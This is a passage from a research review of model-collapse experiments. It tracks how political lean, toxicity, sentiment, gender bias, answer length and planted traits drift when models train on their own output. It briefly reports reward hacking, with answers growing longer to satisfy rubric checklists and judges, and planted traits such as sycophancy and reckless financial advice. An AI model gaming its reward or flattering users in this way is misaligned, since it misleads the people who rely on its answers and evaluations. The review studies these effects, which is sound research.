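*Directional Hallucinations* (2026) provides evidence of a leftward shift in a single round of writing. Four models answered questions about news articles, and a classifier labeled the political lean of sentences that the articles did not support. About 43% of these sentences differed in lean from the source article, and they tended to shift left regardless of the article's lean. The effect appeared in all four models and was weakest in Llama. The models did not train on their answers, so the experiment shows only that models can shift left when they write things their source does not support. Repeated training could preserve or weaken this tendency.

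### Did the tweets become neutral or just vague?

The judge's instructions allow another explanation. The judge is told to give 50 to a post that reflects "a neutral ideology" and −1 to one that is not political, but the instructions don't cover a political post whose position is unclear. A senator from either party could write a tweet such as "Families in our state deserve better, and I will keep fighting for them." The judge might reasonably give it 50, even though it expresses no centrist opinion.

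More scores of exactly 50 would not show whether the models wrote more balanced political statements, wrote more tweets like this one, or were scored by a judge that chose 50 whenever it was unsure.

A general collapse into nonsense seems less likely. In their experiments on quality and variety, Kovač and colleagues found only small losses for the senators' tweets compared with generation 0. But a vague tweet can be fluent, so we can't tell from those results whether the models became less specific.

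Human readers could settle much of this by sorting a sample of the tweets that scored 50 into balanced, vague and incoherent ones. Researchers could also count references to particular bills, policies and opponents in each generation. If those references became rarer but the tweets that still included them took the same positions as before, the move to neutral would mostly be a loss of detail.

The resting point also depends on the judge. A chain that settles at 45 is to the left of what Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scores as neutral, which may differ from the midpoint of American voters or the midpoint between the two parties in the Senate. With a second judge that had a different neutral point, some of the reversals could count as reductions, even if both judges' scores showed the chains moving left.

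Vague text and a pull from pretraining are compatible explanations. A pretrained model may be more likely to produce general phrases than the specific attacks and slogans that senators use, and the judge would then record its influence as a move towards 50. Kovač and colleagues could test for this pull directly by prompting each pretrained model to write senators' tweets before any fine-tuning and comparing their average score with the score that the model's chains approach.

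### Why did GPT-2 move right?

Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-2 moved rightward, which seems to conflict with these results, but the two experiments differ in nearly every part of the procedure.

| | Wang and colleagues | Kovač and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 | Four pretrained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters |
| Starting weights | Probably the previous generation's | The original pretrained weights |
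| Text | News articles made from 64-token continuations | Tweets |
| Decoding in the main chain | Greedy | Sampling at temperature 1.5, with unlikely tokens removed |
| Human text after generation 0 | None in the main chain | Fresh tweets in every round |
| Political measure | Share of articles that a classifier labels right-leaning | Average score from a judge model |
| Runs per condition | One | Five |

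The human text may be the most important difference. When Wang and colleagues kept human articles in GPT-2's training data, the model also became less right-leaning than at generation 0. The two experiments still differ in other ways, so this similarity does not show that the same process operated in both.

Their centrist chain also matches the senators' chains in that the middle category grew, although "centrist" described a news outlet in one experiment and the content of a tweet in the other.

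Decoding could also have pushed the two chains in different directions. Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which can cause sharpening, while Kovač and colleagues used a high temperature with min-p sampling. Min-p removes tokens whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top token's, here one fifth. The combination keeps tokens that are nearly as likely as the top one but removes rare ones, so it could preserve ordinary disagreement while making unusual, extreme wording less common. However, decoding cannot explain the whole conflict, because Wang and colleagues also saw right-leaning articles increase with nucleus sampling.

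The pretrained models may also have started with different tendencies. Even before fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues' classifier labeled far more of GPT-2's articles right-leaning than left-leaning. There is little reason to expect GPT-2 to share the leftward pull that appeared in all four newer models.

The choice of measure can even reverse the apparent direction. Imagine that 55% of a model's texts score 55 on a left-to-right scale and the other 45% score 20. Most of the texts lean right, but their average is about 39, well left of center. If the right-leaning group grew to 60% and the left-leaning texts' score dropped to 5, the right-leaning share would rise but the average would fall to 35.

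Researchers could measure this effect without any new training by scoring the texts from both experiments with both instruments. If the judge's scores also showed the GPT-2 articles moving right, researchers could then run GPT-2 on the senators' tweets, or the newer models on the news articles, to see whether the direction depends on the model or the text.

### Feedback from people can set a different direction

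These two studies appear to be the only published experiments that track political lean over three or more generations of training on model-written text. None of the seven traits that Roe and colleagues planted in their models was a political position.

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues ran a closely related experiment. They trained two copies of the same model on feedback from simulated users instead of plain imitation. These users were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans for one copy, and the reverse for the other. The feedback was based on answer patterns in Pew Research Center surveys.

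The researchers then gave both copies 160 new questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ strongly. They ran the experiment five times for each of three model families. On average, the copies chose different answers on 40.9% of the questions with Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6% with GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% with Mistral-7B. In every run, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback chose answers that were more popular with Democrats.

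Here the human data determined which way each copy moved relative to the other. The copies showed no sign of converging, but the experiment did not repeat the loop, so it could not show where they would settle. Törnberg and colleagues studied repetition only in a simulation in which users choose a model and the model adapts to them. This feedback also differs from the senators' chains because it rewards one answer over another, while fine-tuning on tweets only teaches a model to imitate them.

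The political gap between the two copies shrank steadily as they shared more feedback. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the copies gave different answers to 31.9% of questions when each learned only from its own users, 16.9% when half of the feedback came from the whole population, and 3.8% when all of it did. Törnberg and colleagues ran each condition only once.

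## Do sentiment, toxicity and social bias drift in one direction?

Over 13 rounds of retraining on its own text, GPT-2's toxicity stayed level when the model generated that text by sampling and fell when it used beam search. In a more recent experiment, training on model-written text widened a gender gap in how well a small model recognised people's occupations, but the occupations did not all move in the same direction. Sentiment rises in some chains that pass a text from model to model, but those chains involve no retraining.

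There is little direct evidence. The toxicity result comes from one experiment with an old model. Apart from emotional traits that researchers planted deliberately, none of the retraining experiments described so far tracked sentiment from one generation to the next. Kovač and colleagues scored the sentiment of the human text to see whether it predicted later losses of quality and diversity, so their scores don't show whether sentiment itself drifts.

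### Toxicity in a GPT-2 feedback loop

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2 to finish sentences. They used Real Toxicity Prompts, a collection of about 100,000 web sentences with varying levels of toxicity, and split each sentence into a prompt and an ending. They trained the first model on 20,000 human examples. Each round then added 1,000 more human examples and 4,000 human prompts with endings generated by the latest model. They kept the old data in the training set and started each new model from GPT-2's pretrained weights.

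A text counted as toxic if the Detoxify classifier gave it a score above 0.5. The researchers also counted quotation marks, because repetitive outputs often contained long rows of them. They ran the loop with three random seeds for each decoding method.

| Decoding | Toxic texts, first model | Toxic texts, after 13 rounds | Quotation marks per text, first model | Quotation marks per text, after 13 rounds |
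|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling (threshold 0.9) | 14.5% | 14.5% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Beam search (ten beams) | 14.5% | 11.5% | 2.5 | 5.7 |

Toxicity may have stayed level under nucleus sampling because two effects offset each other. In the human data, 23% of texts were toxic, so the first model's output was milder than its training data. By round 13, the training set held 33,000 human examples and 52,000 model-written ones. If 14.5% of the model-written examples were toxic throughout, the toxic share of the training data had fallen to about 18%. The last model's output was still 14.5% toxic, so it was closer to the training data even though that data had become milder. Taori and Hashimoto similarly explain the small fall in toxicity under beam search by noting that later models had more data and matched it better. A chain of models whose human data grew at the same rate would show how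 much of this improvement comes from extra data alone.

The fall under beam search is better evidence of a consistent direction than most results on political lean, because it is an average over three seeds. It may still be a by-product of narrowing, since the same models' outputs contained more and more quotation marks.

### Why sampling should keep an average stable

Taori and Hashimoto illustrate their theory with photographs that don't show whether a woman is a doctor or a nurse. Suppose people label two thirds of the women nurses. A model that always picks the likelier label will label them all nurses, by the same mechanism as sharpening, and the next model is trained on those labels. If the model samples its labels instead, two thirds of the women are still labeled nurses.

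They also derive a limit on how far any average can move. Suppose each model's output differs from its own training data by at most δ, and each round adds *m* human examples and *k* model-written ones. In the long run, model-written examples make up *k*/(*m* + *k*) of the data. If the data have moved a distance *D* from the human average, the model's output can be as far as *D* + δ from it. The data stop moving when

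*D* = (*D* + δ) × *k*/(*m* + *k*)

which gives *D* = *k*δ/*m*. Adding the model's own error gives a limit of δ(*m* + *k*)/*m* for its output. With four model-written examples for every human one, the output can end up five times as far from the human average as the first model was.

For toxicity, the first model was 8.5 percentage points below the human data, so the long-run limit is 42.5 points. This is too loose to be very useful because toxicity can't fall by more than 23 points. The full formula, which accounts for the number of rounds, gives a limit of about 17 points after 13 rounds. The actual distances were 8.5 points with nucleus sampling and 11.5 with beam search.

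The number of quotation marks under beam search exceeded the limit. The researchers had estimated δ from the first model, so the later models must have differed more from their training data than the first did. The theory predicts stability only if errors do not grow, which beam search does not guarantee.

Taori and Hashimoto overfitted the model, training it for five times as many passes, to make beam search behave more like sampling. A model that fits its training data almost perfectly can reproduce the mix of answers in that data, even if it always picks its top answer. Other researchers had observed this in image classifiers, but it was unclear whether the same was true of language models. After 13 rounds, the overfitted model used 0.8 quotation marks per text, compared with 5.7 without overfitting, and its toxicity was also more stable.

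The remedy raised perplexity on unseen text from 32 to 599. A quarter of the five-word sequences in the output came straight from the training data, compared with 11% for ordinary beam search and 2% for nucleus sampling. Wang, Wu and colleagues later found that the same remedy only delayed the growth of GPT-2's political lean.

Taori and Hashimoto found the same broad pattern with the medium and large versions of GPT-2, which are also old models. They published about eight months before the first version of Shumailov and colleagues' paper, after which most research on such loops turned to quality and variety. Liu and Han's results on vocabulary support Taori and Hashimoto's point about decoding, since they also depended heavily on how the models picked tokens.

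### What a low toxicity score can hide

Detoxify gives most ordinary text a score close to zero, so the score has little room to fall. If 2% of a model's texts are toxic and researchers score 250 texts per generation, they would expect about five toxic texts, typically give or take two by chance. A single chain could easily fail to show a change even if the true rate halved. Taori and Hashimoto avoided this floor effect by starting from unusually toxic text.

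With a threshold of 0.5, the toxic share can miss large changes in toxicity scores and register small ones. If a text's score falls from 0.45 to 0.05, the text has become much milder but the share stays the same, whereas a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 adds one text to the toxic count. Reporting the 90th and 99th percentiles alongside the toxic share would show whether the most toxic outputs had changed.

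Narrowing alone can lower average toxicity in every run, because it removes rude texts with no matching loss of extremely polite texts to offset this. By contrast, losing extreme political posts from both sides equally can leave the average political slant unchanged. A repeated fall in toxicity is therefore weak evidence that a model is biased towards civil text. A repeated rise from a low starting level would be harder to explain by narrowing.

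Repetition could also distort the toxicity scores. Detoxify would probably give a row of quotation marks a low score because it contains nothing rude. The fall from 14.5% to 11.5% under beam search is about one fifth, so a fifth of all outputs turning into harmless punctuation would be enough to explain it. But repetition could also raise the score if a model kept repeating an insult. Researchers could check for these effects by removing repeated passages before scoring.

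Sentiment scores can rise with repetition even when the tone stays the same. VADER, the word-list method in the NLTK toolkit, adds up the scores of individual words and converts the total *x* to *x*/√(*x*² + 15), so that the result lies between −1 and 1. "Great" is worth 3.1 points, so a text in which it is the only emotional word scores 0.62. If the word appears five times, the text scores 0.97. A chain whose texts become longer or more repetitive can therefore look more positive (or more negative) because the same emotional words appear more often.

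A change of format could also mislead a classifier. For *Recursive Artificial Intelligence Training and the Homogenization of Discourse*, an undergraduate thesis at Macalester College, Hemesath (2026) trained an open model on its own answers to 1,000 prompts for five rounds. Later answers were more alike in vocabulary and began to include extensive footnotes and institutional affiliations. Text that looks like an academic report might get a lower toxicity score than a casual answer, whatever opinion it expresses. The thesis is mainly a close reading of one model's answers, and it provides evidence of narrowing but none about tone.

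### Gender bias can grow in both directions

Bias can increase without moving an overall average in one direction. Taori and Hashimoto showed this with a model that labels the activities and people in photographs. For activities in which 60% to 80% of the human labels were female, the first model labelled about 90% of the people female, compared with 70% in the human data. After 16 rounds in which the model supplied most of the new labels, this rose to 97%. For activities with 20% to 40% female labels, the share that the model labelled female fell below 10%. In both groups, the model's labels moved towards the majority gender, as expected from sharpening.

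*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* describes a similar experiment with text. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies from a dataset called Bias in Bios. They included equal numbers from 28 occupations but did not balance women and men within each one. The trained model then wrote new biographies for the next round of training, and this loop ran for five more generations.

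They had the model write biographies in two ways. In the "seeded" version, it continued the first 30 tokens of each human-written biography, so on average about half of the resulting text was written by humans. In the "few-shot" version, it wrote a whole biography for a given occupation from three human-written examples. They trained each version both as a restarted chain and as a continued chain.

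To measure bias, they showed each model human-written biographies that it had not trained on and asked it to choose between the correct occupation and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. For each occupation, they subtracted the accuracy for women from the accuracy for men. They then squared the 28 differences, averaged them and took the square root. Generation 0 in this table is the model trained once on human-written biographies. All figures are in percentage points.

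| Chain | Gen. 0 | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only, continued | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | not run |
| Seeded, continued | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Few-shot, continued | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Seeded, restarted | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Few-shot, restarted | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

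All 20 scores from models trained on synthetic biographies are higher than every score in the human-only chain. The increase from generation to generation is less regular. In the seeded restarted chain, nearly all the increase came in generation 1, with no clear trend afterwards. That looks more like a one-off effect of training on model-written text than a bias that compounds.

### What the human-only chain rules out

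The human-only chain kept training on the same biographies and its gap did not grow, so extra training on biographies is not enough to explain the larger gaps in the continued chains. Loss of general knowledge is not enough either, because the human-only model and the seeded continued model lost almost the same amount. Both scored 42.1% on the MMLU knowledge test at generation 0. By generation 4, the human-only model scored 34.6% and had a gender gap of 12.6 points, while the seeded continued model scored 33.8% and had a gap of 20.4 points.

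This comparison also changes how to interpret the claim that bias grows before general ability falls. In the seeded continued chain, most of the fall in MMLU seems to come from repeated training, regardless of who wrote the text. The restarted models, which did not accumulate that training, still scored 39.1% and 37.3% at generation 5. The gender gap can therefore widen with little loss of knowledge, but the fall in MMLU is a poor sign of when model collapse begins.

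The control does not rule out chance, because the researchers report one chain per condition and the gaps for single occupations vary widely from one generation to the next. Among biographies of fashion models in the seeded continued chain, accuracy was 21 points higher for women at generation 4 and 24 points higher for men at generation 5. For physicians in the few-shot restarted chain, the advantage for men went from 8 points to 52 and then to 17 in three successive generations. In addition, most of the occupation gaps are identical in the two few-shot chains at generation 1, so their first steps are not independent.

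Such instability can raise the overall score even if stereotypes do not get stronger. Squaring the differences removes their direction, so random errors add up instead of cancelling. If the initial score were 13 points and independent errors of 10 points were added to each occupation's gap, the new score would be about √(13² + 10²), or 16.4, which is close to several of the scores in the table. Repeated runs would show whether each occupation's gap has a stable direction.

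Some occupations fit the idea that training strengthens existing stereotypes. In the seeded continued chain, the model's advantage in recognising female nurses over male ones grew from 9 points to 43, rising in each of the last four generations. But in the seeded restarted chain, it went from 27 points to 15, 8, 49 and 12. For attorneys, the first model was 20 points more accurate for men. By generation 5, this gap had grown to about 50 points in two chains, shrunk to 12 in another and disappeared in the fourth.

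It disappeared in the few-shot continued chain, where the model had become much worse overall. Its MMLU score was 24.6%, about what guessing achieves on four-option questions, and its accuracy on occupations had dropped from 80% to 72%. A model that guesses, or that gives everyone the same answer, treats women and men alike. The gap's return to 13.5 points is therefore more likely a sign of decay than of recovery, similar to the floor effect in toxicity scores.

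Two other measures of bias gave mixed results. SoFA, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotypes about different genders, rose in all four synthetic chains, with the largest rise, from 0.51 to 1.02, in the seeded continued chain. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences. The first model did so in 57.8% of pairs, and the final models ranged from 55.6% to 61.6%, with two above the first model and two below. Neither measure has a comparison with models trained only on human text.

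For one measure, the researchers did include a comparison chain trained only on human text. They calculated how much better each model predicted the words of women's biographies than those of men's. This difference grew from 0.093 to 0.106 by generation 4 in both continued chains trained on synthetic text, but it also grew to 0.103 in the human-only chain. It barely moved in the restarted chains, so repeated training, rather than the synthetic text, probably caused most of the change.

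*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* gives reasonable evidence that training on this model's text widens the occupation gap. Its results don't distinguish random drift from sharpening in the later generations, and they give no reason to expect bias to favour one gender across all occupations. They also don't show which feature of the synthetic text matters. In the few-shot chains, the gender of each person was left to the model, so it might have written about fewer male nurses in each generation. In the seeded chains, the human opening often settles the gender ("She received her degree"), and any change would then have to come from the continuation. Counting the women and men in the few-shot biographies would be a simple first check.

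Users can be another source of bias. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies models that influence their own future data. For example, a model that serves one group badly may receive fewer queries from that group. According to *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), the study found that retraining with this kind of feedback can systematically amplify preference bias. Such a loop could push bias in a consistent direction, which imitation alone does not do.

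### Passing a text along without training

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) tracked toxicity and positivity through much longer chains, but without retraining the models. A model rewrote a human text and passed the result to a new copy of itself with the same instructions. Each chain had 50 steps. The researchers tested six chat models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-70B, on 20 starting texts with five random seeds each.

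The models had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. In one starting text, the writer replied angrily to someone who had accused them of lying, calling the accuser an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After 50 rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, the writer still ended the friendship, but in measured language. After 50 continuations, the text had become a loving tribute to a dead friend.

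To find out where the texts were heading, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line between each text's first and last scores:

final score = *I* + *s* × initial score

Differences between the starting texts survive in full if *s* is 1 and disappear if *s* is 0. The resting point is *I*/(1 − *s*), and the researchers call 1 − *s* the strength of the pull. For example, if *I* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.2, the resting point is 0.75. A very negative text at −0.8 would end at 0.44, and a very positive one at 0.9 would end at 0.78.

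Toxicity scores fell quickly to a narrow peak near zero with every model and task, and the pull toward that level was stronger than the pull measured for any other property. Because the scores cannot go below zero, models with rather different tendencies can all end up there, which makes this result less informative than it looks. The estimated resting points for the three tasks differed by at most about 0.004.

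Positivity depended much more on the task. When models rephrased texts, the initial spread of positive and negative texts largely remained. The level at which positivity settled was higher for the two freer tasks, by somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1. This level also varied by model, with Llama3-8B's lower than those of four of the other five models.

The Llama models' texts split into two groups with different levels of positivity, so a single resting point describes them poorly. The fitted line can place that point between the groups, where few texts end up. VADER may exaggerate such a split, since its formula pushes the scores of long, slightly negative or positive texts towards −1 or 1. The direction also differs between studies. Perez and colleagues cite earlier chains by Acerbi and Stubbersfield in which a language model tended to preserve negative information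 over positive.

This design gives clearer evidence of a pull towards a resting point than any of the retraining experiments on tone, because it used varied starting texts, repeated seeds and many steps. The weights never changed, so narrowing through training cannot be the cause. But this also means the result shows only how these models change a text they are given, not what a model learns from thousands of such texts or whether that learning strengthens the tendency.

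Safety training does not seem to be the only source of the pull towards milder text. Perez and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B. The levels at which toxicity and positivity settled hardly differed between versions, although instruction tuning appeared to strengthen the pull towards low toxicity. Under the theory of iterated learning, restarted chains should therefore also drift towards milder text.

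Yet GPT-2's toxicity did not change in Taori and Hashimoto's loop with nucleus sampling. Part of the reason may be that each output began with a human prompt and fresh human text was added every round, whereas the telephone chains received human text only once. GPT-2 may also lack the newer models' tendency toward mild language. Retraining one of the telephone-game models on its own rewritten texts, with and without fresh human text, would test both explanations.

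## Do outputs grow longer or shorter?

Answers tend to grow longer when a judge decides which of a model's answers the next round of training should favour. In one such chain, from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), average length more than doubled in two rounds. There is much less evidence on chains where each model only imitates its predecessor's text, and it shows no consistent direction.

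### What a length measurement can show

Shumailov and colleagues' models and Wang, Wu and colleagues' GPT-2 wrote fixed blocks of 64 tokens, so these experiments could not have detected a change in length.

A length limit can also hide growth. The news summaries in Guo, Shang and colleagues' chain got longer, but the averages can't show by how much because the researchers had cut every summary to at most 20 words.

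A limit on output length can even create a trend. A model stops writing when it produces an end-of-text marker, and it learns when to do so from its training texts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of stopping after each token, so its texts would average 100 tokens without a limit, but the software cuts them off at 200. About 13% of texts reach the limit. If the researchers' code adds an end marker to those unfinished texts, the next model learns to stop sooner, and its average without a limit falls to 87 tokens. After five generations it is 64. If the code instead drops the marker from every text, the next model never learns to stop, and all its texts run to the limit. The average without a limit stays at 100 only if finished texts keep their markers and unfinished ones have none. Either mistake would have the same effect in every rerun, so agreement between runs would not reveal it.

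Whether outputs grow or shrink also depends on the unit of measurement. In Ming Liu's GPT-2 chain, words became longer, so a text with the same number of words would have about a fifth more characters. Sentences can also get shorter while the answer stays the same length, and repeated filler can lengthen an answer that contains less information. Researchers can separate these changes by counting tokens per text, tokens per sentence, and tokens left after removing repeated passages.

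### Imitation without selection

Apart from those summaries, the clearest length result from pure imitation comes from Roe and colleagues, who found that sentences became much shorter in a few chains they had selected because a planted trait grew. These chains were unusual, so they are weak evidence of what normally happens.

Guo and colleagues' repeated runs on sentence structure are better suited to the question. Their human passages ranged from 100 to 300 tokens. But length was not among their four main measures, which covered word frequencies, regular verb forms, sentence constructions and the match between structure and meaning. If the models could end their texts at any length, counting the tokens in those texts would show whether outputs grew longer or shorter, without any new training.

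Length can also change without retraining. In Perez and colleagues' telephone chains, the pull on length was weaker than the pull on toxicity. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on model-written code, describes SlopCodeBench, a test in which coding agents repeatedly extend their own programs. Verbosity rose in most runs. Telling the agents to write good code made the first version less verbose, but verbosity then grew as fast as it did without the instruction.

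### Why selection keeps pushing

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In iterative DPO, the latest model writes both answers, a judge chooses between them, and the newly trained model writes the pairs for the next round. The judge may be a person, a language model, or a reward model, which is trained to predict which answer people would prefer.

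Suppose a model's answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50. It writes two answers to each prompt, and the longer one averages 228 words and the shorter one 172. If the judge picks the longer answer 60% of the time, the chosen answers average 0.6 × 228 + 0.4 × 172, or about 206 words. A model that imitates them will also average about 206 words. If the judge again picks the longer answer 60% of the time in the next round, the average rises by another 6 words.

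| Chance that the judge picks the longer answer | Start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | 194 | 172 | 144 |
| 50% | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 60% | 200 | 206 | 228 | 256 |

The middle row is equivalent to plain imitation, since choosing at random leaves only sampling error. With 5,000 prompts, that error would typically move the average length by less than one word per round. In the bottom row, the judge compares each answer with another from the same model, not with a fixed target length, so the standard rises as the answers get longer.

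DPO can lengthen answers faster than in this example because it also makes the rejected answers, which are shorter on average, less likely. But answers might stop growing in a restarted chain. If each fresh model also moved the average a fifth of the way back towards 200 words, the average would level off at about 223 words.

Ren and colleagues' acronym test shows on a small scale that selection can shift output length without any change to the model's weights. Across five sets of starting examples, the final acronyms averaged 4.2 to 5.4 letters when each round only copied the style of the last. A filter that favoured long acronyms among the common words raised the averages to 5.2 to 7.7 letters, while one that favoured short acronyms gave 4.0 to 4.4.

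### Length in chains with a judge

Yuan and colleagues had a model judge its own answers. They first fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times on a five-point scale. For each prompt, the answers with the highest and lowest average grades became a DPO pair. The researchers trained the model on 3,964 of these pairs, then had the new model produce 6,942 pairs for the next round.

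On the 805 test prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark for following instructions, average answer length rose from 1,092 (probably characters) before the first round of DPO to 1,552 after it and 2,552 after the second. The second increase was larger, but that round also used more preference pairs, so these results do not show that growth speeds up by itself.

Over the same rounds, the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may account for some of this rise, since evaluators tend to rate longer answers higher. In their own blind comparison, they also preferred answers from later rounds. This suggests that the answers improved, although people can favour length as well. They ran only one chain of training rounds.

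In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used a separate reward model as the judge and compared training with and without a length penalty. Their starting model, the seven-billion-parameter chat model openchat-3.5, gave answers with an average length of 1,376 on the same benchmark. The average rose to 2,058 after the first round, which used ready-made pairs of answers from other models and no penalty. In the next two rounds the model wrote its own pairs. Its answers reached about 5,600 by the third round without a penalty, but with one they averaged 1,938 in the second round and 2,045 in the third.

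Liu and colleagues found that some of the added length was filler, with meaningless repetition and needlessly complicated reasoning in the longest answers. Without the penalty, the third model beat GPT-4 Preview in 57.6% of comparisons, but its length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the advantage of longer answers, was lower. They give that rate as 12% in their text and 45.5% in a table, so the size of the difference is uncertain. With the penalty, both rates were about 50%.

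Ren and colleagues instead used another language model as the judge. They trained Llama-2-7B on prompts from Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations with human preferences, and updated the same model in every round. The judge ranked several of the model's answers by helpfulness, and the best and worst became the DPO pair. Average answer length kept rising along with the win rate against the starting model. By the end, answers were far longer on average than those from the starting model or from a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) without the repeated DPO rounds. The researchers plot these lengths as curves but do not list the values.

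The researchers then prompted the judge to act as "a laconic agent" that preferred concise answers. With this prompt, the model's answers were shorter, and their length grew more slowly, but they remained about as helpful. A stronger demand for brevity made them much less helpful.

The experiment with the judge is the best evidence about cause, because only the judge's instructions changed. Together with Liu and colleagues' penalty, it indicates that selection causes most of the growth in length. Ren and colleagues attribute the growth to repeated training amplifying a bias the model already had. That bias may contribute, but the judge's preference for longer answers is enough to explain why outputs grow longer.

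Outputs grew longer in all three chains, despite their different models and judges. But none had a reported rerun from the start. Each round also continued training from the previous round's weights, so these results don't show whether restarting from the original weights would stop the growth.

### How much comes from the judge, and how much from the training method?

A judge can favour length without anyone intending it. Yuan and colleagues told their model to award points for covering more of the question and answering it comprehensively, though their instructions also mentioned conciseness. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares criteria that require something to be present with criteria that require something to be absent. Across 500 prompts at eight stages of training, longer answers met more of the first kind, while length had almost no relation to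 the second. Average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters in that training run and from 2,067 to 3,444 in another. These are correlations within single runs, but a longer answer has more chances to include the items on a checklist.

Even a weak preference for longer answers may be enough to make outputs grow longer. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), earlier research found that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight tendency towards longer answers in the human preference data.

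DPO's formula can add to the effect because it scores an answer by summing how much training has changed the log-probability of each token. If every token gains 0.01, a 100-token answer gains 1 and a 300-token answer gains 3. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues that this dependence on length exists in addition to any bias in the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that SimPO, a variant of DPO, avoids it by averaging over tokens instead of summing.

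Repeating the loop matters as well as the amount of training. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) tested this for formatting such as lists and bold text. After one round of iterative DPO on 20,000 pairs, a model had about as much formatting bias as one trained on 60,000 fixed pairs, and the bias grew in later rounds. Generating new answers each round can reveal more of what the judge rewards. The same should apply to length, although that experiment did not measure it.

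### Holding length steady

Liu and colleagues' penalty works by changing how strongly each pair affects the model. Their training maximises

log σ(β × *pm* + 0.02 × *lm*)

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The preference margin *pm* is how much more the new model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the previous model did, and β scales it. The length margin *lm* is the number of tokens by which the chosen answer is longer. At the start of a round, *pm* is 0. A pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter than the rejected one then pushes the model about seven times as hard as a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer. The model still learns from both, but it learns much more from good short answers.

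Another approach is to correct the judge's scores before choosing the pairs. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the model's own probabilities serve as the judge. In the first round, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Subtracting a small penalty for length from each score made them 21 characters shorter on average instead.

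In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tried to stop iterative training from gradually narrowing the reasons for preferring an answer, such as its tone, clarity or level of detail, to a few dominant ones. They kept the mix of reasons close to that in the original human data by telling the model which qualities to aim for with each prompt. Length bias also fell, although they did not target it, which fits the idea that repeatedly selecting for the same few qualities produces this bias.

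Corrections for length bias can go too far, because some questions need long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weakened the link between length and reward but made the reward model less accurate overall. On prompts where people preferred the longer answer, the model's failure rate more than doubled.

Some newer reward models instead favour shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems with short correct answers and wordy correct ones averaging 477 words. An older model, based on DeBERTa, rewarded the wordy answers, while some state-of-the-art models penalised them. A chain whose judge penalises wordy answers should produce shorter answers in each round, as in the top row of the numerical example. Running the same chain once with each kind of judge would test this.

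## Does a tendency planted in the first model grow, persist or fade?

A planted tendency usually persists or fades when each new model is trained only to imitate its predecessor's text. It can grow each round when preference training keeps updating the same model, much as answers grew longer in the chains with a judge. Most of the evidence comes from Roe and colleagues, who planted seven traits in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models and tracked them through three kinds of training.

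They call repeated fine-tuning "mostly idempotent". An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further, as when rounding to the nearest ten turns 47 into 50 and then leaves it at 50. If fine-tuning on a predecessor's text were idempotent, a trait would be as strong in the tenth model as in the first. Many of the traits faded, so the term fits only loosely.

### Seven traits and one rule for growth

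The traits were sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, superstitious optimism, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, a mystical and effusive tone called "bliss", and "misalignment", which in chat answers meant reckless financial advice.

To plant a trait, the researchers fine-tuned a model on a small set of model-written examples that strongly displayed it. In the simplest set-up, this first model answered open-ended questions about everyday problems. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original chat model on those answers, and that copy wrote the next set. These chains were restarted, meaning that each new model began as a copy of the original, and the researchers added no human-written answers.

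GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. For the NVIDIA trait, it scored general caution, because the researchers thought a view about one company's shares was too narrow to last many rounds. A rise in that score therefore doesn't show that a model became more pessimistic about NVIDIA.

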